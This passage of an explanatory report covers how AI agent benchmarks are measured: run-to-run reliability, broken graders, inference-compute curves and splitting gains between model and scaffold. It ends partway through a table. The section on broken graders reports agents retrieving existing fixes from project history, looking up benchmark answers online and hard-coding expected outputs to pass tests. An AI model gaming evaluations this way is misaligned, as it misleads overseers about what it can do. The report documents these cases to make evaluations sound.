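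In practice an evaluator doesn't know $p$ and has to estimate both numbers from $m$ attempts with $c$ successes. The estimated chance that $k$ attempts all succeed is the fraction of groups of $k$ attempts that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$. With five successes in ten attempts, the estimated chance that two attempts both succeed is 10/45, or 22%. The same method gives a 78% chance that at least one succeeds.

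Real systems show large gaps between their average, best and consistent performance. Bjarnason and colleagues found that, in one scaffold, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% in at least one of five attempts and 15.5% in all five. The stronger Devstral-2 scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a task on which one run of a model earned no points while another completed the first stage and then stalled. On a different task, an Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best score, 0.80, but the Qwen model did not repeat it reliably.

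An average can also hide occasional complete failures. On the repaired ComtradeBench, GPT-5 averaged 0.930 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.924, but GPT-5's worst run scored 0 and Haiku's worst scored 0.787. The logs sometimes show why a model fails in some runs and not others. GPT-4o solved one task in 14 of 30 runs. It began every run by requesting page 0 from a service whose pages start at 1. In the successful runs it eventually tried another page number, and in the 16 failed runs it kept repeating the same request.

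The broadest study so far is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on tau-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with five runs per task. Their twelve measures cover whether results repeat, whether they hold up when tasks are reworded or tools fail, whether the system's stated confidence predicts success, and how much harm its failures cause. Overall reliability improved only a little in 24 months, with moderate gains on tau-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Confidence estimates became noticeably more accurate, and violations of safety rules became rarer. Consistency improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

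The study measures consistency by averaging $(2\hat p-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do, and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if every run fails, so the measure can only be interpreted alongside a success rate. The study used a single scaffold for each benchmark, and a scaffold that retries or checks its work might give a different trend.

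### Broken graders, leaked answers and exploited scoring

These statistics don't help if the grader is wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark OpenAI had earlier recommended to other developers. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Software agents then examined each flagged task in its original code repository, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

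Some of the tests require details that the prompt never mentions, and some prompts are incomplete or misleading, so reasonable solutions fail and scores fall. Other tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The best models still went from 23.3% to 80.3% on this benchmark in eight months. It is hard to see how a system could score 80% honestly if most of the broken tasks reject reasonable solutions, unless it is very good at guessing what the tests require or can find out.

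Cursor, a company that makes coding software, examined successful runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark and concluded that in 63% of them the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the project's version history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus's original score, but its score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved most of those tasks itself. Rerunning the benchmark in a sealed environment is therefore a better test than counting every retrieved answer as a failure, which would understate the model's ability.

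Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the logs from four benchmarks for similar problems, then manually checked a sample of what it flagged. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents found the benchmark's answers online. On two scientific benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. One of tau-bench's own scaffolds included real benchmark tasks among its worked examples. On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks.

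| Problem | Usual effect on the score | What to look for in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Test too strict, or prompt incomplete | Too low | Different models produce working solutions that fail on the same unstated detail |
| Test checks too little | Too high | A run passes although part of the request is missing |
| Leaked answer | Too high | The agent searches for the benchmark's name or the project's later history, then gives the answer with little work |
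| Exploited scoring | Too high | The code contains the expected output as a fixed value |
| Faulty environment | Too low | Crashes, missing files or shutdowns come just before the failure |

Evaluators can catch some grader errors before testing any model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues submitted three prepared answers to ComtradeBench's original grader. Correct records and invented records in the right format both scored 0.987, and an empty file scored 0.648. The grader checked the format and the accompanying report, but not the data. Tau-bench's grader correctly gave zero when the researchers corrupted the final database, but an agent that did nothing got full marks on 5 of the benchmark's 115 retail tasks because those tasks required no change. The general safeguard is to grade the outcome, not the agent's account of it. In an example from Anthropic's guide to agent evaluation, an agent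 may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation is in the database.

Removing bad tasks can change the conclusions as well as the scores. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy rose for all the models, and their confidence estimates looked better. This is because a faulty answer key makes a system that is right and confident look overconfident. An evaluator should write the rules for excluding tasks before seeing which system benefits, apply them to successes as well as failures, and publish the scores with and without the exclusions.

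### The Harness Card

Readers can check few of these choices unless the evaluator publishes them, and there is no standard way to record them yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose accompanying every agent score with a Harness Card, a short, seven-part description of the scaffold. The examples below come from the most elaborate scaffold in their experiment.

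| Part | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Working environment, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker container; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | List of tools, their descriptions, how errors are reported | Task-relevant tools only; structured error messages |
| Context | Size limit, compaction, retrieval, persistent memory | 32,000 tokens; older steps summarised; five relevant past steps retrieved |
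| Scheduling | When the agent retries, delegates, goes back or stops | Three retries with growing delays; can go back three checkpoints |
| Observability | What the logs contain and whether others can audit them | Full logs; last ten checkpoints kept |
| Verification | Checks on the output before submission | Self-checks; output validation; detection of repeated actions |
| Governance | Permissions, protected actions, human approval | List of permitted tools |

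The card would have revealed several of the problems above. For example, it records network access and available files, which determine whether an agent can look up the fix. Evaluators should also record details that the minimum list omits but the evidence shows to matter: the exact model version and test date, the guaranteed and maximum memory, the grader's version, the number of attempts per task, and the token budget and tokens used. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that scaffolds with mostly indistinguishable success rates could differ by up to 40 times in the tokens they used per solved task, a difference that scores alone would not show.

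Companies may be reluctant to publish the details of a commercial scaffold, since they compete partly on its quality. An outside evaluator who tests such a product can still record its version, the date, the visible settings and the cost. The evaluator can then report how well the product performed on that date, but can't credit the result to the model inside it without knowing which decisions the scaffold makes.

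## Measuring the effect of inference compute

A capability curve plots a system's score against the inference compute it may use on each task. Unlike a score at a single token budget, the curve shows how many failed runs would have succeeded with more tokens, up to the largest budget tested.

### Drawing the curve

One set of runs is enough to measure the score at every budget up to a chosen limit. The evaluator gives every run a high budget, such as 10 million tokens, and records the token count at which it first succeeds. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget. Suppose that, of ten runs of a bug-fixing system, seven first succeed at 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.5, 2.4, 4 and 7 million tokens, and three never succeed. The score is then 30% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 2 million, 60% at 5 million and 70% at 10 million.

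This shortcut assumes that the first million tokens of a long run look like a run with a budget of one million. That may be wrong if the scaffold shows the model its remaining budget, because the model might use a quicker approach when the budget is smaller. Rerunning a sample of tasks with the smaller cap would show whether the results differ.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simple way to check whether a curve was still rising at the end. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the institute compare the score $y$ at the token cap with the score at half the cap:

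$$g_{\text{cap}}=\frac{y(\text{cap})-y(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10}2}.$$

Dividing by $\log_{10}2$, about 0.301, converts the gain from one doubling into a gain per tenfold increase. If a system scores 62% at the cap and 59% at half of it, growth at the cap is 3/0.301, or about 10 points per tenfold increase. The 62% is therefore a lower bound. The slope could change beyond the tested range, so ten times the budget might not give 72%.

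McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak when it is below 1 point per tenfold increase in inference compute, or less than 0.3 points over the last doubling. Small benchmarks can't reliably measure differences this small. Their FrontierMath set has 12 tasks with ten runs each, so a single run that succeeds only in the last doubling adds 0.83 points to the score and 2.8 points per tenfold increase to the growth rate. It helps to report the number of these late successes next to the growth rate.

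### What larger budgets added

The institute's main experiment, published in June 2026, used three generations of Claude Opus (4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three of GPT-5 (the original, 5.2 and 5.4). It covered five benchmarks: Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro for software, FrontierMath for expert-level mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam for specialist knowledge, and the hard part of HealthBench for medical advice. The researchers added earlier data from two cybersecurity benchmarks: a set of 71 short hacking challenges, and The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The added data brought the total to 12 models.

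Every model ran in the same ReAct scaffold, five times per task in each condition. The scaffold compacted the context once it passed 130,000 tokens and accepted up to 999 submissions per run. In the feedback condition, it reported whether each submission was correct or, on HealthBench, gave a partial score. In the other condition, it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A separate model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row were essentially the same.

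The table compares scores at the caps with scores at budgets typical of published evaluations, averaged over both conditions. The figure after ± is the spread across models. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
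| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench's figure in the gain column is very small only because its budget grew by little more than a third. Its gain per tenfold increase in budget was nearly as large as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap. All ten models that attempted the hacking challenges were also still improving, even at 50 million tokens. The benefit varied a lot between models on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, where the spreads are nearly as large as the average gains. FrontierMath's average gain also equals only 1.4 of the 12 tasks.

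A flat curve can mean that the runs ended early. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended before using up its budget because the model kept submitting the same answer, so a larger budget could not have changed those scores. An evaluator who sees a plateau should check how many runs were still active when it began.

Published scores rarely come with enough information to place them on a curve. In a review of 61 sources, including model cards and leaderboards, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit and 56% did not report the number of runs per task.

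### Why AISI's two estimates for software differ

AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, reports a much larger effect on software tasks. Raising budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro by about 25%. Most of the discrepancy comes from the different starting budgets. The small gains in the table start from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, the top of the range other evaluators use. The bottom of that range is about 0.9 million tokens for Terminal-Bench and 0.5 million for SWE-bench Pro. Both results fit a curve that rises steeply over the first several million tokens and then flattens.

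AISI does not specify whether the 25% increase is relative or in percentage points. A score of 50% would rise to 62.5% if the increase is relative and to 75% if it is in percentage points. Statements about gains from inference compute need to include the starting and final budgets and the score at each.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A 10-point rise on 100 tasks could mean a system now solves 10 tasks it always failed before, or that it always solves 20 tasks it used to solve half the time. McFadyen and colleagues therefore split improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a solution takes.

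The table converts their regression results into the estimated change from the oldest tested model to the newest, a gap of ten months to a year.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Hacking challenges | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
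| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Most of the progress came from solving new tasks and solving them more consistently. The efficiency figures are harder to interpret because each model's figure covers only the tasks it can solve. A new model that solves harder problems may use more tokens on average even if it uses fewer on the old ones. Selection can also make the efficiency gain look larger. Token use fell by about 60% on the 27 hacking challenges that every model solved, compared with 75% when each model was measured on the challenges it could solve.

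Across models, high token use is a poor predictor of performance. On the circuit-design benchmark in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra used an average of 11.2 million tokens per task and scored 0.748, while GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million and scored 0.478.

On the hacking challenges, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. A team that keeps its token budget small and fixed will therefore miss more of the progress with each new generation. These gains are averages, however, and AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

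### Longer tasks and larger budgets

A fixed token budget tends to cut off the longest tasks first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task with the time the task takes a skilled human, using 211 software tasks and 78 hacking challenges. Tasks that take humans longer generally needed more tokens, though with a lot of variation. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

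The relation between task length and tokens needed is still too rough for setting budgets. AISI describes it as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, but also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. Even with an exponent of 1, an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, while the second description puts the ratio at about a thousand. Evaluators should fit the relation to successful runs on their own tasks before relying on it.

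The token budget also affects a model's time horizon, defined here as the length of hacking challenge it completes 80% of the time. AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases this horizon from about 2 hours to 14 for the best current models. This increase of 2.8 doublings comes only from changing the evaluation.

The token budget also affects the measured trend. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier used the smaller budget and models released since late 2024 to estimate that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. The two estimates cover different periods, so dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 would not give a valid doubling time for the larger budget.

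Some work needs far more than 50 million tokens. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, built with METR, in which an agent must recreate one of 25 existing programs without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program and read its documentation but has no internet access. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the hardest programs would take a human engineer weeks to months to recreate. Many other software benchmarks limit spending to around $1–10 per task, even when the work would take a human weeks.

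Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics program with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which counts as a failure because the benchmark requires every test to pass. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' estimate that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

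MirrorCode scores also depend on the budget. Epoch AI's leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt, while the original paper's limit was 1 billion tokens for all but the largest programs, with no time limit. The 19-day run would therefore exceed the leaderboard's time limit. Memorisation may also inflate scores, because the original programs are public and models have probably seen their code in training. But agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation, so it can't explain all the successes.

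### One long attempt or several short ones

An evaluator can use a token budget serially, on one long run, or in parallel, on several independent runs. Suppose a single 5-million-token run solves a task 60% of the time. Five runs of 1 million tokens are more likely to produce at least one success only if each has more than about a 17% chance of success, since $1-(1-0.17)^5$ is about 0.6. If the task can't be finished in a million tokens, all five short runs will fail.

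McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full token cap with ten runs at a tenth of that cap, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. Splitting the budget raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on SWE-bench Pro only from 67.3% to 70.1%. Ten runs became better than one at a total budget of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and 23 to 30 million on SWE-bench Pro. A short run can answer an exam question, but a software agent has to explore the code before it can fix anything. Newer models gained less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse.

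The best strategy can change with the budget even on the same tasks. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. With 1,000 tokens, choosing among several independent attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the agent revised its work after feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop led 93% to 78%. Each task is worth 6.7 points on such a small benchmark, but a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise.

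Pass@k doesn't measure whether a system can pick the correct answer from several attempts. Suppose each short run in the example above has a 20% chance of success. At least one of the five then succeeds 67% of the time, which is better than the long run's 60%. But if the system picks the right answer in only 70% of those cases, it delivers a correct result 47% of the time.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) found this problem on General AgentBench, which gives agents one large set of tools for search, coding, reasoning and customer-service tasks. Going from one attempt to four increased the chance that at least one was correct by about half. Letting the model judge its own attempts, comparing them in pairs and taking a majority vote all produced smaller gains, and sometimes did worse as the number of attempts grew. GPT-5 was generally worse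 at judging the attempts than the models that had produced them. For tasks without an automatic check, evaluators should therefore also report the score after one attempt is selected.

### Whether to tell the model it was wrong

Feedback on correctness makes a larger inference budget more useful on some benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it was not. On SWE-bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Feedback had no statistically significant effect on success on the other three benchmarks.

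This feedback is realistic when a programmer has good tests or when an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. It is much less realistic when a patient asks a medical question or when nobody yet knows the answer to a specialist question. It can also reward guessing. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could have tried each option in turn.

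The condition without feedback is also generous, because it counts a run as successful if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then made it worse, and did not fall on SWE-bench Pro. An evaluator who wants to know what a user would receive should score the last submission.

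### When more computation stops helping

A curve based on first successes can't fall, because a run that has succeeded stays a success. Li and colleagues instead started a new run for each budget, told the agent to continue whenever it tried to stop, and scored the result at the end. They found that performance often levelled off or declined as budgets grew, and agents failed some tasks with a long context that they had solved with a shorter one. Having the agent summarise its progress or giving it advice from GPT-5 did not prevent this, although the advice raised scores. The results don't contradict AISI's, because Li and colleagues measured budgets by context length, up to 128,000 tokens in one detailed example, whereas AISI counted total tokens across many calls. They do show that extra computation can be wasted or harmful when the agent has no way to keep a correct answer.

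They also proposed a statistical definition of a plateau. For each step up in budget, they calculated the average gain per task and a lower confidence bound for it. The plateau is the budget reached by the last step whose lower bound is above zero. For the open model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the lower bound was above zero for the three steps from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens but not for the step to 128,000, so the plateau was at 112,000 tokens.

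Under this definition, an evaluator may declare a plateau only because the test has too few tasks to detect the gain. Suppose a larger budget adds 5 points with a standard error of 4. The 95% lower bound is $5-1.645\times4$, or −1.6, so the evaluator declares a plateau. With four times as many tasks, the standard error would be 2 and the lower bound would be 1.7, so the evaluator would not declare one.

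Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) report in *When More Thinking Hurts* that long reasoning leads models to abandon correct answers. They tested two older open models with 32 billion weights on competition mathematics. One model found the correct answer to a problem, 220, within 4,000 tokens, then expressed doubt about its counting and changed the answer to 198. The stronger model's accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000.

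Their totals are inconsistent, however. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they count 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. On 60 problems, that net loss of 18 correct answers should have lowered accuracy by 30 points, but they report a rise of 1.1 points. The individual cases are believable, and AISI's HealthBench result supports the same conclusion, but the study is weak evidence for exactly when extra reasoning becomes harmful.

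Training can also limit how much a model gains from a larger budget. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, used reinforcement learning to train small models that had to finish within a fixed number of tokens. With a limit of 4,000, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5-4B improved by 34.8 points over the original model when both had 4,000 tokens, but scored 30.2 points lower when both had 64,000. One of the runs with a limit of 8,000 shows how the curves cross:

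| Accuracy on competition mathematics | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| After training with a limit of 8,000 | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |

Testing only at 8,000 tokens would suggest that training had made the model far better, while testing only at 64,000 would suggest the opposite. The original model did badly at 8,000 tokens mainly because 95% of its answers were unfinished. Forcing the trained model to keep reasoning did not restore the lost accuracy. The loss was much smaller on science and coding questions, where the model trained with the 8,000-token limit came within about 2 points of the original while using far fewer tokens. These were small models, so the result may not hold for the largest ones, but it is still a good reason to measure the full curve of accuracy against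 token limit after every round of training.

Inference compute can replace some training compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about $10^{1.4}$, or 25, times as much inference compute for the same performance. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁶ operations uses 10¹⁶ operations per task. A model trained with 10²⁵ would need 2.5 × 10¹⁷ per task to match it. The smaller training run saves 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but the extra inference exceeds that saving after about 375 million tasks. A company with many customers would therefore use less total compute by training the larger model, while somebody who needs only a few thousand results would use much less with the smaller one. MIRI also found that performance levelled off beyond some inference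 budget in every period it examined, although that budget grew over time.

### Cost per success

The simplest way to compare budgets in money is to divide the average cost of an attempt by the success rate. The average must include failed attempts, because they also cost money. If gotree took three attempts at $251 each to get one success, its cost per success would be about $750.

The table applies this to the bug-fixing system at three budgets, using invented numbers. The last column adds $30 per attempt for review by an engineer who earns $90 an hour and spends twenty minutes on each attempt.

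| Token budget | Success rate | Model cost per attempt | Model cost per success | Cost per success with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 40% | $0.80 | $2.00 | $77 |
| 2 million | 55% | $2.20 | $4.00 | $59 |
| 10 million | 62% | $5.00 | $8.06 | $56 |

The smallest budget is the cheapest if review is excluded but the most expensive if it is included, because the engineer spends so much time on failed fixes. The averages also don't show how much the last few fixes cost. Going from 2 million to 10 million tokens costs $2.80 more per attempt and solves 7 more bugs in every 100, so each additional fix costs $40. That is worthwhile if a fix saves the engineer an hour, but not if it saves ten minutes.

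Cost per success can rise even when the price per token falls. If the price halves and a new model uses three times as many tokens, each attempt costs 50% more. Orlanski compared two upgrades from early 2026 on a coding benchmark that divides each project into checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.6 cost 32% more per checkpoint than Opus 4.5, while GPT-5.3 Codex cost 2% less than GPT-5.2 Codex. Two upgrades are too few to establish a trend.

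Using fewer tokens can lower costs even when prices stay the same. On the hacking challenges that every model solved, the 60% reduction in output tokens would cut the output cost of a solution by 60% at a constant price per token. To separate this effect from price changes, evaluators need to record the date, the price list and separate counts of new input, reused input and output tokens. They can then recalculate an old curve at current prices without rerunning the model.

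## Separating the scaffold's contribution from the model's

A system that scores higher than it did a year ago usually has both a new model and a new scaffold. To divide the gain between them, an evaluator also needs scores for the mixed combinations, such as the old model in the new scaffold.

### Two upgrades and four scores

Suppose a team tests all four combinations on the same tasks with the same token budget (the numbers are invented):

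| Success rate | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 55% | 75% |

The total gain is 35 points. If the team changes the scaffold first, the scaffold adds 12 points and the model adds the other 23. If it changes the model first, the model adds 15 and the scaffold adds 20. Both accounts are correct, and the data give no reason to prefer one. The usual compromise is to average the two orders, crediting the scaffold with 16 points and the model with 19. Economists call this average the Shapley value, and it extends to any number of changes.

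As with the debugger and the larger token budget, the order matters because the two changes help each other. The size of this interaction is

$$I = 75-52-55+40 = 8 \text{ points}.$$

Without the 8 points that appear only when both upgrades are present, the two together would give 67%. Averaging assigns half of those 8 points to each upgrade. Reporting the parts separately is more informative: 12 points from the scaffold alone, 15 from the model alone and 8 from combining them.

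The interaction is harder to estimate than a simple difference because it combines the chance errors of four scores. If each score came from its own 100 tasks, the standard error of the interaction would be nearly 10 points, so an interaction of 8 points could easily be noise. With 1,000 tasks per score, the standard error would be about 3 points. The team should also test the old model in the new scaffold while the vendor still offers that model, because it can't divide the gain between model and scaffold with only the 40% and 75% scores.

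### CORE-Bench

A real case shows how badly averaging can describe what happened. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had tested models on it in a scaffold called CORE-Agent. In December 2025 it reported, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, what happened when it switched to Claude Code. The report puts Opus 4.1 almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, which gives roughly these scores:

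| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Either upgrade alone would have lowered the score by about 9 points, but together they raised it by 27, an interaction of 45 points. Averaging each upgrade's effect with and without the other gives 13.5 points each for the model and the scaffold, although neither helped on its own. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, but the standard error of the interaction is about 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

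The team suggested that Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The first explanation is plausible. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another. If Anthropic did tune the models for Claude Code, part of what looks like a scaffold gain came from training.

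The final score of 95% also includes 17 points from better grading. The team accepted eight answers that the automatic grader had rejected and removed a task that nobody could reproduce any more. Comparing the original 42% with the final 95% would therefore wrongly attribute those 17 points to the scaffold.

In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues later built a corrected version with 39 tasks. On it, Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent and 89.7% in Claude Code. This gap was much smaller than before, but the model used extended reasoning only in Claude Code. Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, while GPT-5.4 solved 51.3% there and 94.9% in Codex, so CORE-Agent produced both the best and the worst score in the study. The researchers attributed 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures to calculating the wrong quantity, whereas OpenCode's came mostly from timeouts,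 missing software and agents giving up.

### Decomposing variance across many systems

Four scores cover only two models and two scaffolds. With more systems, researchers can calculate how much of the spread in scores goes with the model, how much with the scaffold and how much with particular pairs. The cleanest design runs every model in every scaffold several times. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, did this with five open models, five scaffolds, 107 medical tasks and three repetitions. They wrote each average score as

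$$\bar y_{mh\sigma}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_h+\gamma_{mh}+\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ is from it, $\beta_h$ is the same for scaffold $h$, $\gamma_{mh}$ is the interaction and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the variation between repeated runs. Squaring each part and adding it up over all runs gives its share of the variance. Across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance on average, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the scaffold and interaction together accounted for 40%.

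Variance shares are calculated from squared effects, which makes small effects look smaller. In the invented example above, the model accounts for 57% of the variance, the scaffold for 40% and the interaction for only 3%, even though the interaction supplied 8 of the 35 points gained. An interaction with a small share of the variance can therefore matter a good deal to somebody choosing a scaffold.

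### Estimating the shares from public leaderboards

Public leaderboards contain far more systems, but nobody has run every model in every scaffold. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, approached this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. The test takers here are runs submitted to a leaderboard, and the questions are its tasks. The equation is

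$$\ln\frac{P_{aj}}{1-P_{aj}}=\beta_0+\mu_{m(a)}+\gamma_{s(a)}+\delta_a-\mathbf{x}_j^{\top}\boldsymbol\beta-\varepsilon_j.$$

$P_{aj}$ is the chance that run $a$ solves task $j$. The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 at 50% and about 1.1 at 75%. On the right, $\beta_0$ is a constant, $\mu_{m(a)}$ is the model's ability, $\gamma_{s(a)}$ is the scaffold's ability, and $\delta_a$ is the remaining effect of that particular model and scaffold together. The last two terms make up the task's difficulty. The first is the part explained by known features, here the code repository the task comes from, and the second is the part they don't explain. A run is more likely to succeed when its model and scaffold are strong, the two work well together, and the task is easy.

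Bulut applied this to 166 SWE-bench Verified runs submitted between October 2023 and September 2026, and to 143 Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs. Brackets show 95% intervals where Bulut calculated them.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 where models and scaffolds cross | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
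| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |

The first row is misleading because the data are sparse. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. Suppose model A scores 70% in scaffold X, model B scores 50% in scaffold Y, and none of the four appears anywhere else. The 20-point difference could come entirely from the models or entirely from the scaffolds. The statistical method still produces a split, but that split depends on the method's assumptions about how much models and scaffolds vary in general.

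For the second row, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model. This left 10 models and 10 scaffolds whose effects the data can separate. The intervals are very wide because so few remain, and the scaffold term was not statistically significant. Terminal-Bench gives the better estimate because more than half of its 55 models appear in several scaffolds and most runs include five attempts per task.

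These percentages understate how much scaffolds matter, because the scaffold's share is small mainly as a result of the large differences between models. The scaffold variance in the second row is 0.85 in squared log-odds, so its standard deviation is 0.92. A scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises the chance of success on a task from 50% to about 72%. For Terminal-Bench, the rise is from 50% to 62%. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds cross, a model one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of success from 50% to 91%.

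The pair term includes real interaction between model and scaffold, but also run-to-run noise and any differences the labels hide, such as the number of attempts. Data errors can dominate it. Bulut excluded two runs with faulty task-level files that would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. The analysis is also observational, since teams choose their models and scaffolds together, and a strong team may pick the best model and also write a good scaffold.

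Bulut tested the equation by hiding SWE-bench runs whose model and scaffold each appeared in other runs on the benchmark, then predicting their scores. The predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 points when using the average score of the same model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench the equation did slightly better than that average, with an error of 4.1 points against 4.9. Knowing the scaffold added little to these predictions once the model was known.

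### The shares depend on which systems are included

Zhang, Xu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a controlled experiment with three models and three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks. Their scores, averaged over two runs, were:

| | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
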